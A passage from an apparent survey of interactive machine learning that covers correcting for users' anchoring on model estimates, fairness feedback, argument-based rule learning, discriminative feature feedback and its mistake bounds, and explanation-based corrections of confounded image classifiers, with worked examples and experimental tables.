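Hiding the model from users would stop them from adjusting their feedback just to raise its score, but it would also remove the explanations that help them find its faults. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose showing users what the model has learned and then correcting for how this influences their answers.

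Suppose the program shows Alice its estimate, based on the training data, that there is an 89% chance that "best" is relevant to a product's rating. She puts the chance at 90%. Her answer may largely repeat the program's estimate. If the program treats her answer as new evidence, it uses the same training data twice and becomes overconfident.

The remedy assumes that Alice combines what she sees with what she already knew by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the probability on the screen, u her answer, and A a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly her earlier knowledge favours relevance, with 0.5 meaning that it favours neither side. Then

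u/(1 − u) = A/(1 − A) × p/(1 − p).

The program knows p and u, so it can solve for A:

A/(1 − A) = [u/(1 − u)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

For "best", the odds are 9 to 1 in Alice's answer and about 8.1 to 1 on the screen. Dividing them gives 1.1, so A is about 0.53 and she has added almost no information. If the program instead treated her 90% as independent evidence, it would multiply 8.1 by 9 and get a probability of about 99%, well above her answer. For "recommend", the screen in the group's experiment showed 16% and people answered 74% on average. A is then about 0.94, which means they knew something the training data had not shown.

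The researchers analysed data from 45 of the experiment's 48 participants. Participants rated the relevance of 70 keywords from kitchen-product reviews by moving sliders between 0 and 1. For 23 of the 45, every slider started at zero. For the other 22, each slider started at the model's estimate from 500 training reviews. The table shows the error on 4,649 other reviews.

| Mean squared error on test reviews | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the model's estimate |
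|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Feedback taken at face value | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Feedback after the correction | – | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22 people. The two groups did about equally well before the correction, so showing the estimates had done no visible harm. The experiment therefore shows that the correction makes better use of people's feedback, not that it repairs a model they had damaged.

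The correction also may not recover exactly what people knew. Answers from the group that saw no estimates had a correlation of 0.33 with the model's estimates, which is expected if people and data agree about many words. After the correction, the other group's answers had a correlation of about zero, so the method seems to have removed some genuine agreement too. If Alice ignores the screen and answers 90% from her own experience, the program still treats her answer as containing almost no knowledge of her own. Ten of the 22 participants said that they had not paid much attention to the estimates. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people are not fully rational and may stay too close to the first number they see. The experiment also had only one round of feedback, whereas Wu's practitioners reacted to a new score after every change.

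### When a lower score is acceptable

All of these experiments measure improvement by predictive accuracy. This tests prediction alignment, so a user who is trying to achieve reason alignment can appear to make the model worse. A radiologist who stops a pneumonia detector from using hospital markers will lower its score on any test set in which the markers still predict pneumonia. A user may also reject a feature that predicts well everywhere, because they consider it an improper basis for the decision.

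In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) surveyed people about which features were fair to use, then selected features to balance those judgements against accuracy. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable on both of their datasets.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) let people without a background in AI change a loan model. In their first study, 58 people marked decisions as fair or unfair and could adjust the weights of the features. The 28 who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73% on average, and the 39 who changed the weight of car ownership cut it by 63%. When the researchers retrained one model on everyone's labels and weights, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.5%. A bank might accept the lower accuracy for a model that relies less on gender.

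But the benefit was harder to demonstrate. One measure of fairness is the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted, so 1 means equal rates. For gender, this ratio rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. In a second study, 66 people each worked on their own model and saw its accuracy and fairness scores update as they went. When Taka and colleagues combined everyone's feedback in one model, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.0% and the ratio became worse for both gender (0.85 to 0.78) and age (0.68 to 0.53). *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) reported an earlier experiment in which users' weight changes made a model fairer overall, though some people's changes made it less fair.

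A fall in accuracy could therefore reflect a principled choice or a mistake. One way to tell is to ask people again once they know what the feature contributes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses definitions based on Grgić-Hlača's work to separate people who consider a feature fair before knowing its effects, those who consider it fair if it makes the model more accurate, and those who would accept it even if it increased the disparity between groups. A user who removed "problems" from a review classifier might well put it back after seeing its effect on accuracy, but someone who objects to using gender in lending might not change her mind however much accuracy it added. The answers still depend on who is asked, and the features that people call fair may still reflect prejudice.

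## Giving a reason for one case

When Alice raises the weight of "hockey", she changes how her program treats every message that contains the word. She knows that Bob's message belongs under sports because it mentions hockey, but she hasn't thought about how to classify a client's project update that mentions it too. If she could give her reason for this one message, the program would have to work out which other messages the reason applies to.

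Experts have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Možina (2018) points out in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* that a doctor would struggle to write down general rules for diagnosing pneumonia but can easily explain why a particular patient has it. The doctor can give grounds for the diagnosis or say how this patient differs from one with another disease. Researchers have built learning methods around both kinds of explanation.

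### Argument-based machine learning

Možina, Žabkar and Bratko introduced argument-based machine learning in 2007. They built it on CN2, an older program that learns if-then rules. CN2 learns rules for one class at a time, such as approved loans. It starts with a rule that has no conditions, adds one condition at a time, and keeps only the best few candidate rules at each step. It then chooses a rule and sets aside the approved loans that the rule covers. It repeats the search on the remaining loans until its rules cover every approved loan.

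Možina (2009), in *Argumentirano strojno učenje*, his doctoral thesis on the method, illustrates it with five loan applications:

| Applicant | Hair | Account | Regular job | Rich | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Bond | blond | negative | no | yes | approved |
| Mr Grey | grey | positive | no | no | refused |
| Miss White | blond | positive | yes | no | approved |
| Miss Silver | blond | positive | yes | yes | approved |
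| Mrs Brown | brown | negative | yes | no | refused |

A typical rule learner would produce the rule that blond applicants get credit and others do not. This rule is short and correct for all five people, but it would make little sense to a loan officer.

Suppose an expert says that Miss White got credit because she has a regular job. ABCN2, the argument-based version of CN2, must then produce at least one rule that covers Miss White and has "regular job" among its conditions. Its search therefore starts from the expert's reason instead of an empty rule. A regular job is not enough, because Mrs Brown has one and the bank turned her down. So the program adds a condition, which gives the rule "if the applicant has a regular job and a positive account, approve".

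The expert can also use "despite" to give reasons against the label, as in "Miss White got credit despite not being rich." A rule explains a case with arguments attached if all the rule's conditions are true of the case, it contains every reason from at least one "because" argument, and it does not contain all the reasons from any "despite" argument. If a reason is vague, such as "her income is high", the program looks for the best threshold.

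The constraint still allows the program to use hair colour. The rule "if the applicant has a regular job and blond hair, approve" also contains the expert's reason and fits all five applicants, and Možina lists it as acceptable. To exclude it, the expert would have to add that Miss White got credit despite being blond. The constraint also applies only to Miss White. Mr Bond has no regular job, so the program needs another rule for him, and "blond" fits him as well as "rich" does. The expert can be sure that her reason appears in a rule for one applicant, but not that the model has stopped using hair colour, so she gets only a small, local amount of reason alignment.

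Možina restricts arguments to single cases because people leave much unsaid when they explain something. A doctor who cites a patient's fever may not mention, or even notice, that fever is typical of only one kind of pneumonia. A program that applied her reason to every patient would go beyond what she said.

### The refinement loop

No expert will explain hundreds of cases, so the method looks for the few where an explanation is likely to help most:

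1. The program predicts each case using rules learned from other cases, and picks the one with the largest error.
2. The expert explains why this case has the label it has.
3. A knowledge engineer, who acts as go-between, translates the answer into the attributes that the program uses. If the expert mentions something the data do not record, the engineer tries to add it as a new attribute.
4. The program learns again and looks for a counterexample. This is a case with a different label that it now predicts less well, and to which it has applied the expert's reason.
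5. The expert says why the two cases have different labels, and the engineer adds the difference to the argument. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the program finds no more counterexamples, and then the loop starts again with another case.

If the program in the loan example had approved everyone with a regular job, Mrs Brown would be the counterexample. When asked why Miss White got credit and Mrs Brown did not, the expert might point to Mrs Brown's negative account. The argument for Miss White would become "because she has a regular job and a positive account". A rule would then need to include both reasons to cover Miss White, so the rule about jobs and blond hair would no longer cover her.

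But the program asks for this comparison only if it gets something wrong. If it had chosen the rule about jobs and blond hair straight away, it would have classified all five applicants correctly and would not have asked. Možina acknowledges in his 2018 paper that the loop misses cases the model gets right for unacceptable reasons, and that he had not found a good way to select them. The loop is therefore least useful when a model has prediction alignment without reason alignment, which is when its accuracy is most misleading.

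His group also began picking typical misclassified cases. These worked better than the cases with the largest errors, which were often oddities that experts could not explain. Sometimes the expert had no explanation because the data were wrong. In a project on diagnosing tremor, a physician trying to explain one case realised that strong symptoms had been overlooked in the original diagnosis, and changed the diagnosis.

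### Trials with experts

The most detailed trial of the loop comes from chess. A "bad" bishop is one that can do little, typically because its own pawns stand on squares of the colour it moves on. Players broadly agree on the idea but find it hard to define. In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008) took 200 positions from real games and had two experts, a woman grandmaster and a FIDE master who were also co-authors, judge the black bishop in each. Each position came with about 100 numbers that the chess program Crafty uses to evaluate positions. They trained on half the positions and tested on the other half.

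The first rules, learned without arguments, classified 72% of the test positions correctly. The program then showed the experts a bishop that was not bad and had them explain why. They replied that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. Crafty's measure of mobility counted every piece in the bishop's way, so the researchers programmed a new one that counted only pawns. The program then found a counterexample, a bishop that could move freely but was still bad. The experts explained that in this position more pawns stood on squares of the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre. The researchers added a score for such pawns, and the argument became "mobility is high and the score for bad pawns is low". The program set the thresholds itself. The resulting rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions, and none of those bishops was bad.

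After eight rounds, with seven arguments and five new attributes, accuracy on the test positions had reached 95%. Možina writes in his thesis that the same two players had also tried to define a bad bishop by hand, and that their rules scored 56%. Calling every bishop "not bad" would have scored about 61%, since 78 of the 200 bishops were bad. The players' explanations of a few positions led to a good model even though their general rules did worse than a constant answer.

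Some of the gain came from the new attributes rather than the constraint on rules. Three other learners that used these attributes but no arguments also improved, though none did as well as ABCN2. Asking for a reason is therefore useful partly because it shows which information is missing, and any learning method can use that information. The approach also depends on someone being able to program what the expert says. In one position, the experts explained that the bishop and queen together threatened the king. The researchers could not turn this into an attribute, so the program had to look for another counterexample.

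A second experiment shows that arguments can improve a model's rules even when its accuracy is already high. Možina and his colleagues used 2,400 artificial records of pensioners applying for a fictional benefit towards the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. They had generated the data from known rules, so they could check what the program learned. Without arguments, it classified 99% of test cases correctly, but it missed the rules about distance from the hospital and most of those about past contributions, and it learned a false rule that refused everyone over 89. Adding arguments for seven cases raised accuracy only to 99.8%, but close approximations of the distance rules replaced the false rule. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the training labels with random ones, ABCN2 scored 92% and CN2 89%, though the arguments in that test contained no errors.

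Arguments do not always make the rules easier to accept. In a study of 298 patients over 65 with bacterial infections, a physician explained 32 of the deaths. With her arguments, ABCN2 estimated the risk of death better than CN2 and three other methods, although it classified only slightly more patients correctly than CN2 did. About half of its rules for death differed from CN2's, but the physician could not say which set was easier to understand. Možina suspects she gave too many arguments with only one reason each. For one patient she listed eleven, and a rule needed to contain just one of them.

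### What wrong arguments do

Možina tested whether mistaken reasons from experts would spoil the learned rules by attaching random arguments to 2, 5, 10 or 20 training cases on 25 standard datasets. Each case had up to five arguments, with up to five reasons in each. Accuracy rose slightly on some datasets and fell slightly on others, and he found no significant difference from learning without arguments. He concluded that an expert's arguments are unlikely to do harm, since they should be better than random ones.

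This is reassuring only about random mistakes, which do not reinforce each other. Experts' mistakes can be systematic. A loan officer who believes that people from a certain district do not repay will give that reason repeatedly, and if past decisions reflect the same belief, the data will seem to confirm it.

Because ABCN2 must use the reasons it receives, the models in this experiment contained rules built around nonsensical ones. Their accuracy hardly changed, so stable accuracy is not evidence that the reasons in a model are good.

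### Saying how two cases differ

An argument is a reason why a case has its label. In discriminative feature feedback, a person instead compares two cases. For example, the learner labels a picture of an animal as a zebra and shows an earlier picture of a zebra as its justification. The person answers that the animal is a horse and that, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes. If the learner's label is right, the person gives no feedback.

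The feature can distinguish one class from another without being typical of a whole class. Stripes, for example, distinguish zebras from horses but are a poor sign of a zebra, because many animals have them. The word feedback described earlier mostly concerned predictive features, such as "filibuster" for articles about politics. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, argue that features that distinguish classes help when there are many classes, since each feature has to separate only two of them, or even just part of one from part of another.

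*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato) cites ALICE (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) as one practical use of the idea. ALICE, mentioned earlier, uses people's descriptions of how two classes differ to add classifiers to a model.

To prove anything about such feedback, Dasgupta and colleagues had to define a good teacher. Their component model assumes that all cases fall into m groups, which the learner does not know, and that every member of a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other, and the teacher names that feature. For example, the groups might be land mammals, sea mammals, fish and birds. The teacher can use "lives in water" to separate land mammals from fish, even though sea mammals also live in water.

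The learner keeps a list of rules, each attached to an animal it has seen, and a default answer for animals that fit no rule. Suppose the first animal is a horse, so that the default is "mammal, like the horse". Three rounds might then go as follows:

| New animal | Learner's answer | Teacher's correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | Mammal, like the horse | Fish: it lives in water | Lives in water → fish |
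| Dolphin | Fish, like the seahorse | Mammal: it breathes air | Lives in water and does not breathe air → fish |
| Sparrow | Mammal, like the horse | Bird: it has feathers | The fish rule, and: has feathers → bird |

No rule fits the seahorse, so the learner wrongly gives the default answer, mammal, and then makes a fish rule from the feature the teacher names. The dolphin fits the fish rule but is not a fish, so the learner narrows the rule by adding the opposite of the named feature. The sparrow leads to a second rule, for birds. The learner can now classify animals it has not seen. A trout fits the fish rule. A whale fits neither rule, so it gets the default answer. A penguin swims, but it breathes air and has feathers, so the learner calls it a bird.

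Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so limiting the number of conditions also limits the number of mistakes. The learner never has more than one rule for a group, because a group's rule always fits all its members. A rule starts with one condition and gains at most one more for each of the other groups, so with m groups it has at most m conditions. With at most m rules, the learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, or 16 with four groups. This limit holds for any number of features, even an infinite number. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that, under these assumptions, any learner's worst-case number of mistakes grows at least with the square of m.

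Every condition in the finished rules is a feature that the teacher named or the opposite of one. The teacher therefore has to supply all the features the rules need, whereas ABCN2 can add conditions of its own, such as blond hair. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, one reviewer objected that the method seemed to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. After the discussion, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but accepted that this feedback is not much harder to give than labels.

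The 2018 experiment used a simulated user, so it doesn't show how hard it is for people to give such reasons. Dasgupta's team tested the method on 101 animals with seven labels and 21 yes-or-no features. After each mistake, the simulated user picked at random a feature on which the two animals differed. In the run they describe, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

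A person would probably choose more sensible features, but the bound depends on her naming differences that hold beyond the two cases she is looking at. Suppose that in the second round she had said that the dolphin is large. This does separate it from the seahorse, but the fish rule would become "lives in water and is not large", and a shark would then get the default answer, mammal. If she corrected that by saying that sharks live in water, the learner would add a second fish rule and mistake the next dolphin for a fish again. The model can allow for this by treating small and large fish as separate groups, but that makes five groups and raises the bound from 16 to 25.

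### The fewest possible mistakes

The component model describes one kind of teacher, but Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) studied how well a learner can do with any kind. They define a teacher as a label for every case and the feature she would name for each pair of cases with different labels. A learning problem is a set of possible teachers, and the learner is not told which one it has.

They then define each problem's dimension as the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force, whatever the learner answers and whichever earlier case it cites. The opponent chooses the cases and the teacher's replies as the learning goes on, but at least one possible teacher must fit everything so far. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the dimension is also the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee without making random choices. The best learner considers every answer it could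 give and picks the one that would leave the lowest dimension if it turned out to be wrong. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one. This requires going through all the possible teachers, so the theorem is more useful as a standard for judging practical methods than as a method.

One of their examples fits the loan officer well. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets all the conditions in at least one of R sets, each with at most M conditions, and refuses everyone else. The dimension is then at most RM. With three sets of up to four conditions, the learner makes at most 12 mistakes, however many other facts are on the application form. Unlike the component model, this version does not require a single feature that separates each pair of groups.

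But the officer must know the bank's real conditions. If the learner wrongly approves someone by comparing her with an earlier applicant, the officer has to name a condition that got the earlier applicant approved and that the new one fails. If the learner wrongly refuses someone by comparing her with a refused applicant, he has to name one of the conditions that entitle her to credit and that the other applicant does not meet. Naming some other true difference between the two people would break the assumption. The chess players' own rules scored 56%, which suggests that even experts may not know their conditions in this form.

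Bar Oz and colleagues also show how much naming a feature can help. In their most extreme example, each case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and the label always matches one of them, but the learner does not know which. The learner starts with two labelled cases, one with "no" for every feature and one with "yes" for every feature. It answers "no" each time, citing the all-"no" case, until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the feature that determines the label, and the learner makes no further mistakes, so the dimension is 1.

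A learner that receives only labels can make an unlimited number of mistakes. After any number of rounds, infinitely many features still match all the labels so far. The opponent can always present a new case that has some of these features but not others, so either answer can turn out to be wrong.

The contrast depends on the list being endless. With a million features, a learner could go with the majority of the features that still fit the labels. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make at most 19 mistakes. That is still many more than one, but a person who can label a case in seconds might find 19 corrections less trouble than finding the one feature that matters. The example also assumes that the teacher knows the whole rule and reveals it at the first opportunity.

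### Teachers who make mistakes

All these bounds fail if the teacher breaks the assumptions even once. Dasgupta and Sabato therefore allow for exceptions, such as the platypus, that do not fit the groups. The teacher may give misleading feedback on these cases. Treating each exception as its own group may force the other groups to split so that every pair of groups stays separable. In the worst case, a collection that would otherwise form a single group needs more groups than there are features.

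Their learner instead narrows a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more often than exceptions could account for, and it deletes rules that become too long. With four groups and three exceptions, it is guaranteed to make at most 119 mistakes. Sabato's *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) lowers the bound to m(m − 1) + mk for m groups and k exceptions, which is 24 in this example.

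If three exceptions could all point to the same misleading feature, a person must give even a valid correction four times before Dasgupta and Sabato's learner changes the rule. This conflicts with EluciDebug's principle of always honouring feedback. Applying every correction immediately would avoid the repetition, but the learner would then also apply mistaken ones.

For problems in general, Bar Oz and colleagues guard against wrong feedback by having the learner discard everything it has learned and start again after d + 1 mistakes, where d is the problem's dimension. With a perfect teacher, the learner would make at most d mistakes, so one more means that some of the feedback was wrong. If the teacher errs in at most k rounds, the learner makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes in total, or 65 when d is 10 and k is 5.

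They also prove that no learner can do much better on every problem. Learning from labels alone is safer when the teacher makes errors, because each wrong label eventually causes little more than one mistake. With discriminative features, one teacher error can cause about d mistakes, because the learner may keep citing a wrongly labelled case as its justification, and the features the teacher names in reply then give no information about the true rule. In the worst case with a dimension of 10, a teacher who errs in about one round in 40 can leave the learner wrong in more than one round in five, however long the training lasts.

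Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato constructed that worst case with a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret into parts, so a teacher's errors may do far less harm in everyday problems. In the component model, for example, Sabato's bound implies that each exception adds at most about m mistakes, although the dimension is on the order of m². It is not yet known why a teacher's errors do more harm in some problems than in others.

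## Correcting the explanation of a prediction

Možina's refinement loop can miss a model that gives right answers for unacceptable reasons. To notice this, the user has to see what the model's predictions depend on. In a transparent model like EluciDebug's, she can read the weights and set them directly. She can't interpret the weights of a neural network, so she sees a post-hoc explanation and corrects that instead.

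Suppose Alice is training a network to tell huskies from wolves. Most of the wolves in her photographs stand in snow and most of the huskies do not, so snow is a confound. The network labels a husky in a snowy garden as a wolf, and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction is brightest on the snow. Changing the label to "husky" would correct this one answer, but the network could fit the photograph as an exception and keep relying on snow. To prevent that, Alice needs a way to reject snow as a reason for the prediction.

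Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure for this, which they called explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the program picks an unlabelled case, predicts its label and explains the prediction. What the user does next depends on the result:

- If the prediction is right and the explanation is sensible, she does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, she gives the correct label. The program does not ask her about the explanation.
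- If the prediction is right but the explanation is not, she marks the inputs that should not have counted.

Under these rules, Alice can only relabel the husky. She can't reject the snow until the network correctly recognises a wolf and the heat map highlights the snow around it. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the user can correct the label and the explanation together, so Alice could mark the snow behind the husky straight away.

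### Adding altered copies

Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, turns the user's marks into new training examples. It explains predictions with LIME, which hides random regions of a photograph to test how they affect the prediction, then shows the user only the few that affected it most. For each region the user marks as irrelevant, CAIPI makes several copies of the photograph with the same label but different content in that region. The new content can be random values, some other value, or the same region from another training example of the same class. If the user marks three regions and CAIPI makes five copies for each, it adds 15 examples and retrains the network.

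The copies still show the wolf but no longer the snow, so a network that relies on snow will misclassify them. Filling the gap with content from other wolf photographs would mostly add more snow, which would leave the confound in place.

A simple linear classifier shows why the copies work. Suppose it computes a score as

score = w₁ × (shape of the animal) + w₂ × (amount of snow) + b.

Two copies of one photograph have the same value for shape, but their values for snow are 0.2 and 0.9, so their scores differ by w₂ × 0.7. If training gives both copies the same score, w₂ must be zero and snow no longer affects the score. In a support vector machine, the scores are exactly equal only for copies that lie on the edge of the gap between the classes, so in general the copies push w₂ towards zero but may not make it exactly zero.

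CAIPI changes only the data, so it works with any kind of model and any method of explanation. But the original photographs of wolves in snow stay in the training set, so the copies have to outweigh them.

### Penalising reliance on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the training loss instead. Their method needs a model for which one can calculate how the output changes with each input, as one can for neural networks. The loss has three parts:

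loss = −Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

- Right answers: p(n,k) is the probability that the model gives to class k for case n, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This part is small when the model gives the correct classes a high probability.
- Right reasons: A(n,d) is 1 if the user has marked input d of case n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the log probabilities change when that input changes slightly. The sum runs over all cases and inputs, but only marked inputs add to it.
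- Small parameters: θ(i) are the model's parameters, and this standard penalty keeps them from growing large.

Suppose a two-class model adds up weighted inputs, with a weight of 2 for snow, and gives a 90% probability that a photograph shows a wolf. The gradient for snow is then 2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. If the weight were 0.5 and the animal's shape kept the probability at 90%, the square would be 0.16. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shifting weight from snow to shape.

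Each mark applies to a single case because an input may be irrelevant in one photograph and important in another. Ross and colleagues penalised the use of marked inputs rather than banning it, since the marks may be imprecise. They penalised wrong reasons but did not reward right ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant input should be.

Developers normally choose a number like λ₁, the strength of the penalty, by checking accuracy on held-out data. But the wolves in Alice's held-out photographs stand in snow too, so this check would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal in size. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one made the model no better than guessing.

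Several later methods keep the penalty but change the explanation or the meaning of the marks. RBR ("right for the better reasons") replaces the input gradient with an explanation based on second derivatives, which takes much more computing. CDEP, the method of *Interpretations are useful* (2019), separates the contribution of a marked group of inputs to a prediction from that of everything else, so it can penalise combinations of inputs as well as single ones. In HINT, the user instead marks the parts of the input the model should use, and the loss grows with the distance between her marks and the heat map.

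### Experiments with planted confounds

To test these methods, researchers often plant a confound in a dataset. Because they know where it is, a simulated user can mark it perfectly. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of every image in a dataset of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. Their network classified 96% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 55% with the squares. After the simulated user marked the squares in the training images, accuracy returned to about its original level.

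Teso and Kersting report a similar experiment in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, using small pictures of clothes in ten classes. The uncorrected network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of every training picture raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%, about the same as the penalty of Ross and colleagues (85%). A person would have had to mark the square in tens of thousands of pictures to achieve this.

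Other experiments needed fewer marks. Ross and colleagues made coloured grids that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 grids, 5% of the data, made it learn the top-row rule, and 50 marked grids were enough if every training step included some of them.

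When Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on the same grids, the effect of the corrections depended on the model. A support vector machine that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed, while a version that concentrates its weight on a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the simulated user preferred. A correction may therefore fail because the model is poorly suited to learning what the user wants.

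Friedrich's team compared six methods in one set of experiments, again with a simulated user. On the pictures of clothes, their uncorrected network scored 58.3%, against 89.1% for a network trained and tested without the squares. The table shows how many percentage points each method raised or lowered the score. Correct marks cover the whole square, or the whole garment for HINT. Incomplete marks cover only the top half of that area, and meaningless marks lie on neither the square nor the garment.

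| Method | Correct marks | Incomplete marks | Meaningless marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross) | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Same penalty on a coarser heat map | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With correct marks, three of the methods removed nearly all the damage. The last column shows the results with meaningless marks, which should change nothing if a method really uses the feedback. CDEP still gained 12 points from them, and on the digits it gained 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 from correct marks. Friedrich and colleagues therefore doubt that its improvement comes from what the user marks. Meaningless marks also made RBR's training collapse, which is a serious weakness if users make mistakes. HINT gained nothing from complete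 marks but 21 points from incomplete ones, so its results on this dataset are hard to interpret.

Incomplete marks reduced the effectiveness of altered copies the most, because half of the square remained in every copy. This method also needed many more marked images than the penalty on input gradients, which worked with a few dozen. The penalty is the safest choice in these tests, at least for a confound that the user can see and that stays in one small area.

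None of these experiments measured how long people took. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) cite a 2007 experiment in which people took twice as long to label a document and mark its relevant passages as they did to only label it. They found almost no studies that compared different ways of using such marks.

### Confounds that nobody planted

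Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, worked with an accidental confound. They photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf on a nutrient gel, taking one set of images with an ordinary colour camera and another with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. About half of the infected samples had visible spots.

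A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for healthy and infected samples, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 99% was suspiciously high for a hard task. The heat maps showed that the network was recognising infected samples by the gel, which reflected light differently under infected leaves, even when the leaf had visible spots.

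A plant physiologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction by turning this one decision into a mask for every image. They then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to GradCAM heat maps, which are computed from one of the network's last layers. The new heat maps highlighted the leaf and, for infected samples, often the spots.

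After the correction, balanced accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on test images in which the gel still predicted the answer. The team had no images without the confound, so they painted over the gel. With the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With the average colour of whole images, the original network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. The correction therefore made the network better at detecting disease, despite the lower score on the original test.

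The correction worked less well on the ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but none of the settings tried made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the camera, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera does not record. Rejecting a bad reason may therefore not be enough when the data contain too little evidence for a good one.

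A model may also replace one bad reason with another. Friedrich and colleagues tried all six methods on photographs of skin lesions, where the known confound was a coloured patch beside the lesion. Most of the methods reduced the attention to patches in the heat maps, but none improved accuracy on photographs without patches. After one correction, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a confound the researchers had not known about. Similarly, if Alice rules out snow, her network might start to rely on pine trees, so she would have to look at new heat maps after every correction. Marking only the animal as the right reason would not be enough either, since a network can use the animal and the trees together. Friedrich and colleagues recommend collecting marks for both right and wrong reasons.

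Ross and colleagues also suggest a method for when the user does not know the confound. The program trains a model, finds the inputs it relied on most, trains another with a penalty for relying on those inputs, and repeats until accuracy drops. An expert then picks the model with the most acceptable reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model did as well as one trained on digits without squares, although no one had marked the squares.

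### When the explanation is wrong

All these corrections assume that the explanation describes the model correctly, but it may not. Ross and colleagues built a dataset that joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to predict the class. Removing the flower measurements from the test cases cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network depended on them. But LIME reported only one important input, a tumour measurement. Someone who relied on LIME would have seen no reason to correct the model.

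Input gradients did reveal the flowers. They are computed directly from the model, so they accurately measure how it responds to small changes in the input, but not to large ones. If the network predicts "wolf" with very high confidence, making the snow slightly darker may have almost no effect, even if removing all the snow would change the prediction.

Different explanations can also disagree about whether a correction has worked. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the grey square each kind of heat map highlighted in the images of digits:

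| Share of the square highlighted | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 23% | 39% | 60% |
| After the penalty on input gradients | 0% | 13% | 32% |

The zero is expected, since the training penalised exactly this quantity. The other two columns show that the correction also had an effect beyond the explanation it used, but they do not show that the network ignores the square. Accuracy settles that question on this dataset, because the corrected network scored 98.8%, the same as one trained without squares. LIME was therefore probably exaggerating the network's remaining reliance on the square. Alice could run such a test only if she collected photographs of wolves without snow and huskies with it. Accuracy on those photographs would be better evidence of reason alignment than any heat map.

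### What a marked region leaves out

Even a faithful heat map can show only which parts of an image matter to the prediction, not why they matter. Hartmann and Sonntag make the same point about highlighted words. Suppose the wolves in Alice's photographs are mostly grey and the huskies mostly black and white, and the network tells them apart by colour. The heat map would highlight the animal's coat, as it should, and Alice might approve it. If she did suspect that the network was relying on colour, marking the coat as irrelevant would also tell the network to ignore the shape of the body.

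Altered copies partly solve the problem, because the program can change one property of a region and keep the rest. CAIPI recoloured the marked pixels in the coloured grids, and it could add copies of the wolf with a brown or a white coat. But someone must first work out that colour is the problem, which a heat map does not show. Concepts such as "grey fur" let users specify such corrections more precisely.

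### Cases that make a poor model look good

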